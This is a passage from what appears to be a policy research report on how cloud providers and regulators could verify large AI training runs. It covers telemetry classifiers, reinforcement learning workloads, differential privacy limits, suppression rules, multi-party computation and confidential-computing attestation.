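Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect declarations from customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. The provider first gathers telemetry from known jobs on each kind of cluster it offers and uses it to set thresholds or build a classifier. It then verifies the customer's identity, asks what the hardware is for, and checks the answer against the telemetry. If the classifier's result is inconclusive, the provider investigates further.

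In the example with 1,000 jobs, suppose that 9 of the 10 customers who are training say so. Their alarms match their declarations, so the provider doesn't need to pursue them. That leaves 31 customers whose telemetry looks like training although they declared something else. Only one of them is hiding a training run, so declarations have made the remaining alarms less reliable. But a false alarm does much less harm, because the provider asks the customer about the job before reporting anybody. Thirty-one conversations with customers who each rent a large cluster seem manageable.

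A company that says it is serving a chatbot can point to its steady internet traffic, and a laboratory can name its simulation program. The provider can also choose how readily the classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator searching for covert training would tolerate more false alarms than a provider that does not want to bother honest customers.

A declaration can also make classification easier. Kimpson's system learns only from recordings of the declared work, in his case idling, reading prompts and generating text, and flags anything that looks different. It needs no examples of training, so nobody has to anticipate every form that training might take, but the recordings must cover everything the customer is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip and of reading prompts, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.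 A large customer whose programs change every week would need new recordings every week.

### Training that mostly generates text

Reinforcement learning is harder to identify as training because much of the work is inference. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it after pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge, fixed body of text. Because the model changes with every update during reinforcement learning, it has to keep writing new answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating these answers takes substantial computing resources, and that longer answers take more.

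Generating text can take up most of a training run. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that, on one task in which a language model scored the answers, generating them took 71% of the time, scoring them 7% and adjusting the weights 22%. If the same chips do all three in turn, most 30-second windows will look like inference. To avoid false alarms, a provider might flag a workload only when most of its windows look like training, but it would then miss this run. It would do better to look for short bursts of training that recur at regular intervals.

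Newer training systems make the problem worse. According to *ReFlow* (2026), many now generate answers and update the model's weights at the same time on separate hardware. Some chips in a training run therefore do only inference, possibly for weeks. A classifier that correctly labels those chips as doing inference would miss that they are part of a training run.

The amount of computation the provider would overlook depends on how the developer uses the answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a model learns once from everything it writes, generation therefore takes about a quarter of the operations, leaving aside scoring. Generation can still take most of the time, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

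Now suppose the model writes ten equally long answers to each question and learns from only two. Generation takes 20 units of computation and learning takes 12, so generation accounts for 62.5% of the total. If the whole run takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a provider that counts only operations on the chips adjusting weights will find 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

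*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses "update fraction" to mean the share of computation spent on updating the weights. The developer chooses this fraction in its training settings, which the provider can't normally see. The European Commission's rule on artificial training data probably requires developers to count the computation spent on generation as well.

Network records could help show that the two groups of chips belong to the same training run. The chips that write answers need regular copies of the updated weights and have to send their answers back to the chips doing the updating. Chips that serve the public send their answers to the internet and rarely need new weights. A provider that can see these flows might recognise the run, although nobody appears to have tested this on a commercial cluster.

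Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that the signatures of training would change as algorithms and hardware changed, and that providers would have to update their classifiers. Their list of expected features, which includes constant utilisation, describes pre-training much better than it describes reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning and small experiments

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It involves the same forward and backward passes as pre-training, so a classifier should label it as training, and Rahman and Tajdari included it among their training runs. That label is correct but may not be useful for enforcing a rule on very large runs. Such a rule doesn't need to cover a company that spends a day adapting a free model to answer questions about its own products.

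The provider can usually dismiss such a job by looking at how many chips it used and for how long. But the provider can't see where the weights came from, as is also true when a run resumes after a pause. If a rule counts the computation spent on the original model toward the total, only the customer can supply that number.

Fine-tuning can also leave a weaker trace. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that this shortens the optimizer's step, the part of training that stands out most.

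Many small training runs can look like one large run. If a developer uses 20,000 chips to train 200 experimental models on 100 chips each, telemetry shows training on every chip, but the provider still has to separate the jobs to find the size of the largest run.

Adding up all the computation that looks like training could greatly overstate the size of a developer's largest run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of research spending on computation at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models that were never released, and other research. Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

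### Whether "training" is the right category

Financial figures from 2026 show why a simple division into training and inference is becoming less useful. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of the year, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares $4.1 billion for what press reports called training at Anthropic with about $2.7 billion for inference.

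Research and development is much broader than training, though. It includes generating synthetic data and the stage of reinforcement learning in which the model generates responses, both of which look like inference to a classifier. Epoch AI itself treats the $4.1 billion as Anthropic's entire research compute budget. Even a cloud provider that classified every chip's work correctly would probably get a different split from the one in the company's accounts.

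Final training runs may be a small part of a developer's total spending on computation. If two thirds of that spending goes to research, and final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research share, they account for about 6% to 15% of the total. These percentages come from different companies and years, so the result is only a rough guide. But a regulator trying to find one very large run would be looking for a small part of the developer's computation, and that run may itself include a lot of inference.

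Some proposals for international agreements, including one that Rahman and Tajdari cite, would restrict large training runs but allow inference. Such a rule depends heavily on classification, and a developer could do a growing share of the work behind a new model on chips that the classifier labels as permitted. It would be more useful to check whether a chip's output is used to update a model's weights than whether the chip itself is training. The provider can't determine this from the chip's own counters, so it would need network records or an explanation from the customer.

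Reporting rules based on the total computation behind a model depend much less on classification. The provider can find the few customers who could have crossed the threshold from billing records, then use telemetry to check whether their explanations are plausible. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference. That still seems right for pre-training, although the evidence comes from at most eight chips at a time.

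A regulator could also drop the distinction between training and other work and apply a rule to anyone who uses more than a certain amount of computation. Billing records would then be almost enough to check compliance. But the rule would also cover companies that only serve models trained by others, and the regulator would have to decide whether those companies should have the same duties as the developers.

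## Why a few large customers cannot be hidden in an aggregate

A rule on very large training runs applies to individual companies, so the verifier has to find out what a particular customer did. Governments used lockdown statistics to measure the movement of groups. If movement in a district had fallen by 60%, the government did not need to know who had stayed at home, so operators could delete small counts or add noise and still provide a useful figure.

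*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) explains why statistics about a group can be harmless to its members. A study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 established the link between smoking and cancer, so anyone who meets a chain smoker can now infer that the smoker has a high risk of cancer. The smoker may dislike that and may pay more for insurance. But a smoker born after 1972 has lost no privacy, because the researchers never had that smoker's data.

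A 60% fall in a district's movement reveals little about any one resident, because the figure would be the same without that person. But if one customer uses 80% of a provider's AI chips, the provider's total mostly reveals that customer's use.

### How much a verifier could detect

Differential privacy makes a published result almost equally likely with or without any one party's records, which puts a precise limit on detection. Suppose a provider publishes figures that protect each customer as a whole, and a verifier uses them to judge whether a certain customer carried out a forbidden training run. For any method the verifier chooses, let S be the set of possible figures that would lead to an alarm.

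Now compare two situations that differ only in what this customer did. In one it carried out the forbidden run, and in the other it did permitted work. By the definition of differential privacy, the chance of a figure in S in the first situation is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the chance in the second, plus δ. The first chance is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate, so

detection rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-alarm rate + δ

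With an ε of 1, a δ of zero and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is at most 2.7%. A verifier that ignored the data and accused 1% of customers at random would catch 1% of the violators. In a cloud with 10 forbidden runs and 1,000 permitted jobs, a verifier using the protected figures would make about 37 false accusations for every violator caught, even at the 2.7% maximum.

Some versions of differential privacy cover only adding or removing a customer. Under those versions, replacing a forbidden run with permitted work counts as one removal and one addition, which doubles ε and raises the limit to 7.4%, still too low to be useful for enforcement.

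A better algorithm can't overcome the limit, because the derivation holds however the verifier chooses S. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the same result in another form, showing that the false-alarm rate and the share of violations missed cannot both be very small. The verifier may have other evidence, such as a tip from an employee, but the published figures will add little to it.

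Researchers also use this reasoning in reverse. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that privacy auditors measure how well an attack works and calculate the smallest ε consistent with its success. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* detected 98.9% of training windows in unprotected telemetry, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. A test with those rates for whole customers would clear 96.9% of innocent customers and 1.1% of violators, a ratio of about 88. According to another inequality that Kifer and colleagues list, this ratio can't exceed e<sup>ε</sup>, so ε would have to be at least 4.5. An ε of 4.5 would allow someone who thought it 50% likely that a customer was training to become 99% sure.

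Publishers sometimes accept high values of ε. Kifer and colleagues calculate that the settings for the 2020 US census redistricting data would let an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate detect up to 49% of cases in a test about one person's record. They add that a high ε is often less dangerous than it looks, because the publisher spreads it over many statistics instead of using it all to expose one person. But a verifier checking a cloud customer would want to use all of it on one question about one party, which they consider unusual.

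Collecting evidence for longer doesn't resolve the conflict either. If the provider publishes a figure every week with an ε of 1, five weeks of figures have a total ε of 5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the highest possible detection rate rises from 2.7% to 99%, but only because the customer has lost nearly all its protection.

### Protecting chip-hours instead of customers

The provider could apply the guarantee to a smaller unit, such as one chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour). The noise then only has to hide whether a customer used one chip-hour more or less. With an ε of 1, the average size of the noise is one chip-hour.

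A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 38,200 H100s over 90 days takes about 82.5 million chip-hours. Noise of one chip-hour barely changes that figure, so the verifier can see almost exactly how much the customer rented. Only the problems that affect unprotected billing records, such as uncertain utilisation and number formats, then limit detection.

This guarantee barely protects the customer. Privacy losses add up, so the ε for the customer's whole usage is 82.5 million, which is too high to limit what anyone could learn. Google's guarantee for single trips had the same weakness.

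*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal version of this for statistics on firms. Its method, called unit splitting, divides each large record into many small ones and then protects each piece. A firm split into k pieces has k² times the privacy loss of a single piece. (The paper's measure of loss corresponds roughly to the square of ε, so this agrees with adding up the ε of each piece.) The stated purpose is to give large firms less protection so that the statistics stay accurate.

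### How statistical offices handle large firms

Statistical offices have the same problem whenever they publish figures about businesses. In *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) worked with a US census of employment and wages that covers over 10 million establishments, or single business locations. An establishment can be an ice-cream shop with a handful of staff or Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees in one Californian county.

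If statisticians added only enough noise to hide one employee, the region's employment figures could still reveal the size of Disneyland's workforce very precisely. Hiding the entire resort would take so much noise that the figures would be meaningless. Statisticians can often mask unusual people without losing much, but unusual firms are the ones whose effect on the economy they most want to measure.

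Capping each firm's contribution doesn't help much. Seeman and colleagues give the example of four retailers with 5, 5, 10 and 1,000 employees, 1,020 in all. If the publisher caps each retailer at 10, the total drops to 30. If it sets the cap at 1,000 so that the largest retailer counts in full, the noise needed for an ε of 1 has an average size of 1,000, about as large as the total.

Most statistical offices therefore rely on suppression, but with rules based on more than the number of firms. The American Statistical Association describes two of them. Under a dominance rule, the office withholds a total if a few firms contribute more than a set percentage of it. Under a p-percent rule, it withholds the total if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's contribution too precisely by subtracting its own from the total.

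Suppose four customers use 80%, 10%, 6% and 4% of a provider's chip-hours, and the provider publishes the total. The second customer can subtract its own usage, which leaves 90% for the other three. If it uses that figure as an estimate of the largest customer's usage, the estimate is too high by 10 points out of 80, or 12.5%. An office that withholds totals when such an estimate is within 15% of the true value would withhold this one.

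The third customer can make the same calculation but gets 94%, an overestimate of 17.5%, and an outsider who uses the whole total overestimates by 25%. The second and third customers together could get within 5%. A suppression threshold like a phone operator's might miss this problem completely. If the minimum were three customers, the total would pass because it includes four.

Such rules can withhold most figures even where there are many more firms. Webb and colleagues report that the US employment census suppresses about 60% of roughly 3.6 million statistics. Even then, the method protects only against an attacker who adds and subtracts published figures and has no outside information. Each state can also publish its own statistics, and a state's release combined with a national one could undo the protection for firms in another state. A similar danger would arise if several cloud providers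 or governments published overlapping figures about the same few AI developers.

Combining several providers' totals could shrink the largest customer's share of the sum. That would protect the customer better against rivals, but the verifier would learn even less about whether that customer had broken a rule.

### What cloud customers want to keep secret

A cloud customer may not need to hide its presence, since a well-known AI developer can hardly conceal that it uses AI chips. The customer may instead want to protect its content, its users' personal data, or its competitive secrets, and the records used to check a compute threshold expose these to very different degrees.

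A provider can count chips and hours without reading the customer's content. The main risk is that detailed telemetry could indirectly reveal something about the model's design, because the telemetry can depend on that design.

The users' personal data includes what people type into a chatbot that the customer runs on rented machines, which for the provider is part of the customer's content. Network logs may also include the internet addresses of people who connect to the service, but a verifier needs only the volume of traffic to see whether a cluster is serving the public. In a service with a million users, one person's questions barely change that volume. Aggregation can therefore protect the users of a chatbot for much the same reason that it protects phone subscribers, even when it cannot protect the company.

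Competitive secrets include a training run's size, start date and chip type, as well as the model's design. The chip type could reveal the developer's likely costs and how much it depends on one supplier. Billing records contain the type and number of chips and the dates.

The model's design is a harder case because the provider would have to infer it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an experiment in which magnetic signals from a GPU's power cables revealed the layout of a neural network. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites the same work, along with research in which traffic between a chip and its memory revealed models' architectures and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). It also cites studies in which a program sharing the machine recovered such details from power readings, other counters and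 timing.

These findings show that the leak is possible, but ordinary cloud records probably reveal less. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the findings come from settings where nobody was trying to fool the observer. A probe on one chip also captures far more detail than a provider's minute-by-minute record of each server's average power.

Richer measurements used to catch disguised training will probably also reveal more about the design of permitted models. WAVE, the system that reads 24 detailed counters with a slow profiling tool, identifies kinds of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. A provider can reduce the risk of exposure by deleting the readings once it has classified the work, though its staff could still see them until then.

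### What rivals already know

Some information that a developer might call a competitive secret is already public. Meta published the number of parameters in Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text it trained on, so anyone can estimate the training computation. Anthropic disclosed half a year of its spending on computation in the filing for its stock-market listing. Rivals can use this information as well as a verifier can, though neither company published it for verification.

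Data centres are also difficult to hide. Satellite images can show a large new building, and applications for construction or power permits can indicate roughly how much electricity it will use. If a rival learns that a site has 100 megawatts, it can roughly estimate the site's capacity from NVIDIA's example of 40,000 Rubin chips in a data centre of that size. Capacity is much less informative than billing records, because it doesn't show which customers are renting the chips or whether they are training anything. A developer might divide a site among a chatbot, small experiments and one large run.

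Precision matters to firms as well. Webb and colleagues note that Disneyland and Microsoft publish their employee numbers rounded to the thousands, and suggest that this may indicate how much protection such firms need. A company that doesn't mind people knowing it has around 125,000 employees may still object to a monthly figure exact enough to reveal a small round of layoffs. Similarly, an AI developer could accept that the public knows it trains very large models, but not want rivals to know that it added 8,000 chips on a particular day.

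The value of a secret also depends on when it comes out. News that a model's training exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could help a competitor decide when to launch its own model if it came out three months before the release, but may surprise nobody afterward. Public information therefore weakens a developer's case for hiding the rough scale of its work much more than its case for hiding current projects.

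### Giving small customers more protection

The provider doesn't have to protect all customers equally. Most are far too small to carry out a very large training run, so the provider could hide their usage completely and reveal more about the few that are large enough.

A single amount of noise can achieve this. Suppose the provider reports how many chips each customer used, but first adds Laplace noise with an average size of 10,000 chips. The ε for whether a customer used its chips or none is then its true number of chips divided by 10,000. The table shows how often the best possible test would detect each customer's usage with a 1% false-alarm rate.

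| Chips used | ε | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 54% |
| 60,000 | 6 | 94% |

This is the best reply to the argument that privacy and detection are incompatible. The limit still applies to every customer, but ε is higher for larger customers, so a verifier could usually recognise a customer with 60,000 chips while learning almost nothing about one with 1,000.

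The verifier has more trouble telling customers apart when their sizes are close to a threshold. For a customer with 40,000 chips and one with 36,000, ε depends only on the difference of 4,000 chips, and is 0.4. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of customers of the smaller size would catch only 1.5% of those of the larger size. The provider could add less noise, but customers of every size would then lose protection.

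Seeman and colleagues' framework allows other relationships between size and protection. The publisher announces a formula that gives the maximum privacy loss for a record of any size. Each firm can use the formula to work out its own guarantee, but that result stays confidential because anyone who knew it could use the formula to estimate the firm's size.

*Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024), a paper from the US Census Bureau, develops methods in which protection weakens more slowly as establishments get larger, so that even very large ones keep some protection. This is a clear improvement for a payroll total. A verifier of training runs would gain less, because it needs the protection to be weak for customers above the threshold. Detecting 90% of those customers with a 1% false-alarm rate requires an ε of at least 4.5 for them, whatever formula the provider uses for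 the rest.

Webb and colleagues object to such schemes on policy grounds, because it is hard to justify giving some firms strictly weaker guarantees than others. They propose obscuring a firm's exact figures rather than its presence in the data, which is often public knowledge. Each firm gets an interval around its true value, and noise makes the values within that interval hard to tell apart. Larger firms get more uncertainty in absolute terms but less relative to their size.

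Webb and colleagues favour basing these intervals on square roots. Suppose a cloud provider treats two numbers of chips as close if their square roots differ by at most 10. The interval then runs from 100 to 900 for a customer with 400 chips, and from 36,100 to 44,100 for a customer with 40,000. Rivals would have only a vague idea of the small customer's size but would know the large customer's size to within about 10%, which still leaves around 4,000 chips of uncertainty in each direction.

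Their objection is weaker for compute thresholds than for employment statistics. An employment census collects the same facts from Disneyland and an ice-cream shop, so both can reasonably expect the same confidentiality. A compute threshold singles out large projects because lawmakers consider them more important to oversee. If that reason justifies extra duties, it can also justify somewhat less confidentiality, at least towards the authority that enforces those duties.

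### Privacy for a protected group

A more radical option is to give some parties no privacy guarantee. Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed a model that guarantees privacy to members of a protected group but not to members of a targeted group. They were partly motivated by the conflict between citizens' privacy and counterterrorism.

Kearns and colleagues designed algorithms that search social networks for members of a targeted group. Finding out whether a person belongs to the group may require surveillance, a background check or a medical test, so the algorithms rank whom to examine first. They add noise to this ranking, which limits what the search reveals about protected people. The researchers tested the method on two large social-network datasets.

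In a cloud, the targeted group would be the customers that cross the legal threshold, and the protected group would be all other customers. The limit on detection wouldn't apply to the targeted group, so the verifier could catch nearly all of its members if the other evidence were good enough. Billing records would also let the provider rule out most customers with little effort, whereas investigators looking for terrorists may have no such records.

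The difficult cases are customers that have enough chips to cross the threshold but don't use them for training. If the rule applies only to training, a company that runs a chatbot on 60,000 chips belongs in the protected group, but the provider has to examine the company's telemetry or ask it questions to find out what the chips are doing. Similarly, a nurse travelling to a night shift during a lockdown was allowed to travel, but someone had to examine her movements or ask her about them to know that.

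Such a company has a good claim not to be reported as a suspect, because the rule gives the regulator no reason to know about its business. The provider therefore has one more reason to question customers before contacting the regulator, and a reason to delete the records of those who turn out to be innocent.

A firm that did train a model above the threshold has a much weaker claim. If a law requires it to report the run, it cannot fairly complain that the regulator learned about the run. The disclosure also doesn't imply that the firm did anything wrong. For instance, a firm that had reported its run under the 2023 US executive order would have lost very little if its provider had confirmed the run.

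Firms might answer that governments can misuse what they learn. Heim and colleagues take this concern seriously, especially when a provider in one country serves customers in another, because states competing over AI have strong incentives to misuse such access. A developer may owe a report to its own government but have good reason to keep the same facts from a foreign one. So a developer's claim to secrecy depends on which government is asking, and a threshold in one country's law doesn't determine what another country may know.

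The firm also keeps its claim to confidentiality from rivals. A tax office knows what companies earn without sending the figures to their competitors, and a regulator could handle reports of training runs in the same way. Differential privacy for whole customers suits this arrangement badly because it hides the firm from everyone who reads the figures, including the verifier.

The firm can fairly object to revealing facts that the rule does not require, even to its own regulator. To establish that a run passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the regulator doesn't need to know how the developer designed the model, which chips it chose, or how far the total exceeded the threshold.

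## Reporting that a threshold was crossed while revealing little else

Selective disclosure means releasing one answer while withholding the data behind it. For example, a cloud provider can calculate whether a customer's training run passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and tell the regulator only "yes" or "no".

Aggregation protects each party by hiding it among many others. When a provider answers "yes" about whether one customer crossed a threshold, the answer protects that customer only by revealing little else. Because the answer concerns a single customer, it can be exact, and a verifier can act on it.

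Repeated questions can weaken that protection. If the regulator asks every week, the first "yes" shows the week in which the run passed the threshold. If it asks about ten thresholds, each twice the last, it can estimate the size of any run in that range to within a factor of two. A law that relies on selective disclosure should therefore limit which questions the regulator may ask, and how often.

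### From a national total to a named report

The table orders four possible designs by how much the regulator learns. The examples are invented.

| Design | Example | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Providers rented out 900 million chip-hours this quarter | Following trends |
| Count of large runs | Seven runs passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Comparing with the number of runs that developers reported |
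| Flag for a coded customer | Customer K41 passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Opening an inquiry |
| Named report | A named company passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Enforcing the rule |

Heim and colleagues recommend national totals for making policy, for instance to find out who lacks access to computing power, but such totals can't show whether anyone broke a rule. The least revealing design that can show this is a count of large runs. If developers have reported five runs and providers count seven, developers may have failed to report two. But two providers may also have counted the same run, and the regulator would have to ask for more detail to find out which happened.

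With a coded flag, the provider replaces the customer's name with a code, such as K41, and keeps the list matching codes to names. This probably protects customers less than it seems to, because so few can afford a run this large. Anyone who has read about a developer's contract with the provider could guess who K41 is, just as a colleague can recognise somebody's phone trace without a name on it.

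Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider could refuse access to the necessary hardware until the developer proves it has notified the government. The provider would then need to report only customers without such proof. This looks like the best arrangement for honest developers, since the regulator learns nothing new from the provider. The arrangement works only if developers know in advance that a run will pass the threshold.

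### One report, step by step

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, and developers must report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The steps below adapt Heim and colleagues' proposal and add a final step, deleting the telemetry.

1. The provider searches its billing records for customers with enough hardware to pass the threshold, and verifies their identities. Only its own staff see the results. A leak would expose the customer's name, number of chips and rental dates.

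2. The provider calculates the customer's total on its own computers. At peak speed the chips could perform 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and at a measured utilisation of 34% they perform 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Nobody outside the company sees either figure. A rival who obtained them could estimate how much training the customer's next model might receive.

3. The provider runs a classifier on the telemetry to judge whether the chips are training. The engineers who operate it can see weeks of power, network and chip readings. A leak here could show when the project started, paused and resumed, and might give clues to the model's design.

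4. The provider asks the customer what the chips are doing. The customer might answer that it is training a single model, or several smaller ones that each stay below the threshold. The provider's compliance staff see the answer, and a leak would expose the customer's plans in its own words.

5. The provider sends the regulator the customer's name or code, the threshold, the word "passed", the calendar quarter, and whether the figure relies on billing records or measured utilisation. The regulator doesn't see the number of chips, their type or the telemetry. A leak would still warn rivals that a very large model may be coming.

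6. The provider deletes the telemetry and keeps the report and the invoices. A later leak can no longer expose the readings, but nobody can check the classifier's result either.

If providers run the classifier before asking for declarations, they don't have to ask customers whose telemetry clearly shows some other kind of workload. Asking first, as Heim and colleagues suggest, seems better for enforcement, because customers must commit to an answer before they know what the provider has noticed.

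A plain "passed" also doesn't show how close the total was to the threshold. If the customer's true utilisation was 32% instead of 34%, its total was 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the right answer was "no". An error of two percentage points is normal even for good measurements, so the provider should probably be allowed to answer "too close to tell".

Deleting the data is the most debatable step. Heim and colleagues want providers' records to help investigators determine who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and suggest that providers keep detailed data confidential unless a legal case requires it. A customer who disputes a report also needs evidence. As a compromise, the provider could give the customer a copy of the readings and keep only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In a dispute, the customer could produce the readings and the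 regulator could use the hash to check that they were unaltered. But a guilty customer would have an incentive to destroy its copy, so the provider would still have to keep the data for flagged cases until the regulator closed them.

### When a developer rents from several providers

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at one provider, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> at a second and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> at a third. Its total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but no provider sees a customer above the threshold. The developer may have rented chips wherever they were available, with no intent to hide anything. Ansari lists this lack of totals across providers among the main limits of billing records.

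Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a central body that would collect reports from every provider. They assume fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and report large jobs under a customer identifier instead of a legal name. The central body would add up each customer's jobs and flag any suspicious total for inspection, without treating it as proof of a violation. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect few companies to be affected.

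To add up jobs, the central body must know about those far below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest a reporting level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for each job, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. That level already looks too low for current chips. At 34% utilisation, a single rack of 72 Rubin chips would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about four months with 16-bit numbers, or in two weeks with 4-bit numbers. The central body would therefore learn much more than who crossed the threshold, because it would receive reports about many companies that will never come near 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

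They argue that the system would work based on assumptions about what providers can record, not a trial with real cloud data. They consider the technical side fairly easy but the politics hard, because countries would have to agree on the body and its procedures. Providers could start exchanging information voluntarily before countries agree.

If each provider invents its own customer codes, the central body can't tell that K41 at one company is the same customer as R07 at another. If all providers compute codes from company names with a public formula, anyone can run the formula on a list of AI developers and see which codes match. Providers could avoid both problems by using a formula with a secret key that they share with each other but not with the central body. Even then, the central body would hold the size and timing of every large job in one place, so a leak there would expose far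 more than a leak from any one provider.

### Adding totals without pooling them

Providers could also use secure multi-party computation to add up a customer's usage without revealing their own figures to anyone. The technique, as *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) defines it, lets several parties jointly compute a result while keeping their inputs private. Cloud providers have their own reasons to want this privacy, since they compete with each other and each would like to know how much a big customer spends elsewhere.

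The simplest version splits each number into random parts. In units of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer used 60 at provider A, 30 at B and 20 at C. Each provider picks two random numbers below 1,000, then chooses a third so that the last three digits of their sum equal its figure. It keeps one of the three numbers and sends one to each of the other providers.

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Sum |
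|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure (60) | 412 | 873 | 775 | 2,060 |
| B's figure (30) | 250 | 91 | 689 | 1,030 |
| C's figure (20) | 907 | 504 | 609 | 2,020 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 569 | 468 | 73 | 1,110 |

Each provider adds the three parts it holds and announces only the last three digits. The announced numbers add up to 1,110, whose last three digits are 110, the correct total. Provider A has seen 250 from B and 907 from C, but these are random, so A learns nothing from them about B's 30 or C's 20.

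The total can still reveal information, because each provider can subtract its own figure. With only two providers, each would learn the other's exact figure. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a design for markets in private data that releases a total only if enough parties take part, much as a phone operator suppresses small counts. Providers could go further and use the same kind of technique to compare the hidden total with the threshold, so that no one learns anything except whether the customer passed it.

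No such protocol can detect a false input. If provider B enters 15 instead of 30, the total is 95 and the developer appears to be below the threshold. This is harder to catch because the regulator never sees B's figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses checking declared computation against physical measurements of the chips, which would test the inputs themselves.

Mismatched identities cause a similar error. If a developer rents under its own name from one provider and through a subsidiary from another, the protocol would calculate two totals, each too small. Somebody has to find out who owns the subsidiary before the calculation starts, much as banks check who ultimately owns a risky client.

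A provider can also prevent the calculation from finishing, because many protocols that stay secure when most participants are dishonest stop if they detect misbehaviour. The regulator would then get no answer, so the law would need to treat a provider that disrupts the calculation like one that fails to report.

### What a customer could prove

In all these designs, the regulator has to trust the provider's figures. Confidential computing could let the customer supply its own evidence. It is a form of hardware isolation that hides content from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran.

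*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes confidential computing on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. The hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the operator never has. It also produces an attestation, which is a measurement of the software loaded at launch, signed with a key that a remote party can trace to the manufacturer.

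The same mechanism could produce attested telemetry. Suppose the developer, the provider and the regulator agree on a small metering program. It runs next to the training software inside the protected environment, totals the operations across all chips and outputs one signed line, "above 10<sup>26</sup>" or "below 10<sup>26</sup>". The regulator checks the signature and confirms that the agreed program produced the line, without seeing the training code, the data or the number of chips.

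According to Heim and colleagues, customers might also prove that they ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that they did not train on a certain dataset. They add that researchers have done less work on auditing training this way than on auditing finished models.

Proving that a run stayed below a threshold is harder than proving that it passed one. Attestations from 10,000 chips can show that those chips did very little, but they don't cover another 30,000 chips that the developer left out. The regulator needs a complete list of chips, and a cloud provider's billing records are a good source. Billing records and attestation therefore work best together, because the regulator can compare the number of chips billed with the number that submitted attestations.

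Confidential computing may also weaken the provider's existing methods. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's protected mode switches off detailed profiling and some timing functions because they could leak protected information. Basic readings of power and chip activity still worked in their tests. But if large customers widely adopt this mode, a provider that relies on detailed counters may lose that data and would need an agreed metering program to replace it.

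### How many chips it can cover

By April 2026, NVIDIA had released a protected mode for confidential computing on servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, although it leaves the links between the chips unencrypted. Ansari's statement that month that confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several AI chips was therefore already out of date.

On the newer Blackwell chips, the hardware encrypts those links too. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trained models on eight B200s with protection on and off. With 16-bit numbers, protection made training 10% to 13% slower, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between chips. That would add 9 to 12 days to a 90-day run. With 8-bit numbers, each training step took 18 seconds instead of 14.5, a slowdown of 24%. The 24% figure may be more relevant because training is moving to shorter number formats.

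Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on only one machine. Protection on this system also blocks direct transfers between chips in different machines, so the data has to go through both machines' main processors. They did not measure how much this slows the transfers, but it could be a serious obstacle for a training run in which thousands of machines exchange data in every cycle.

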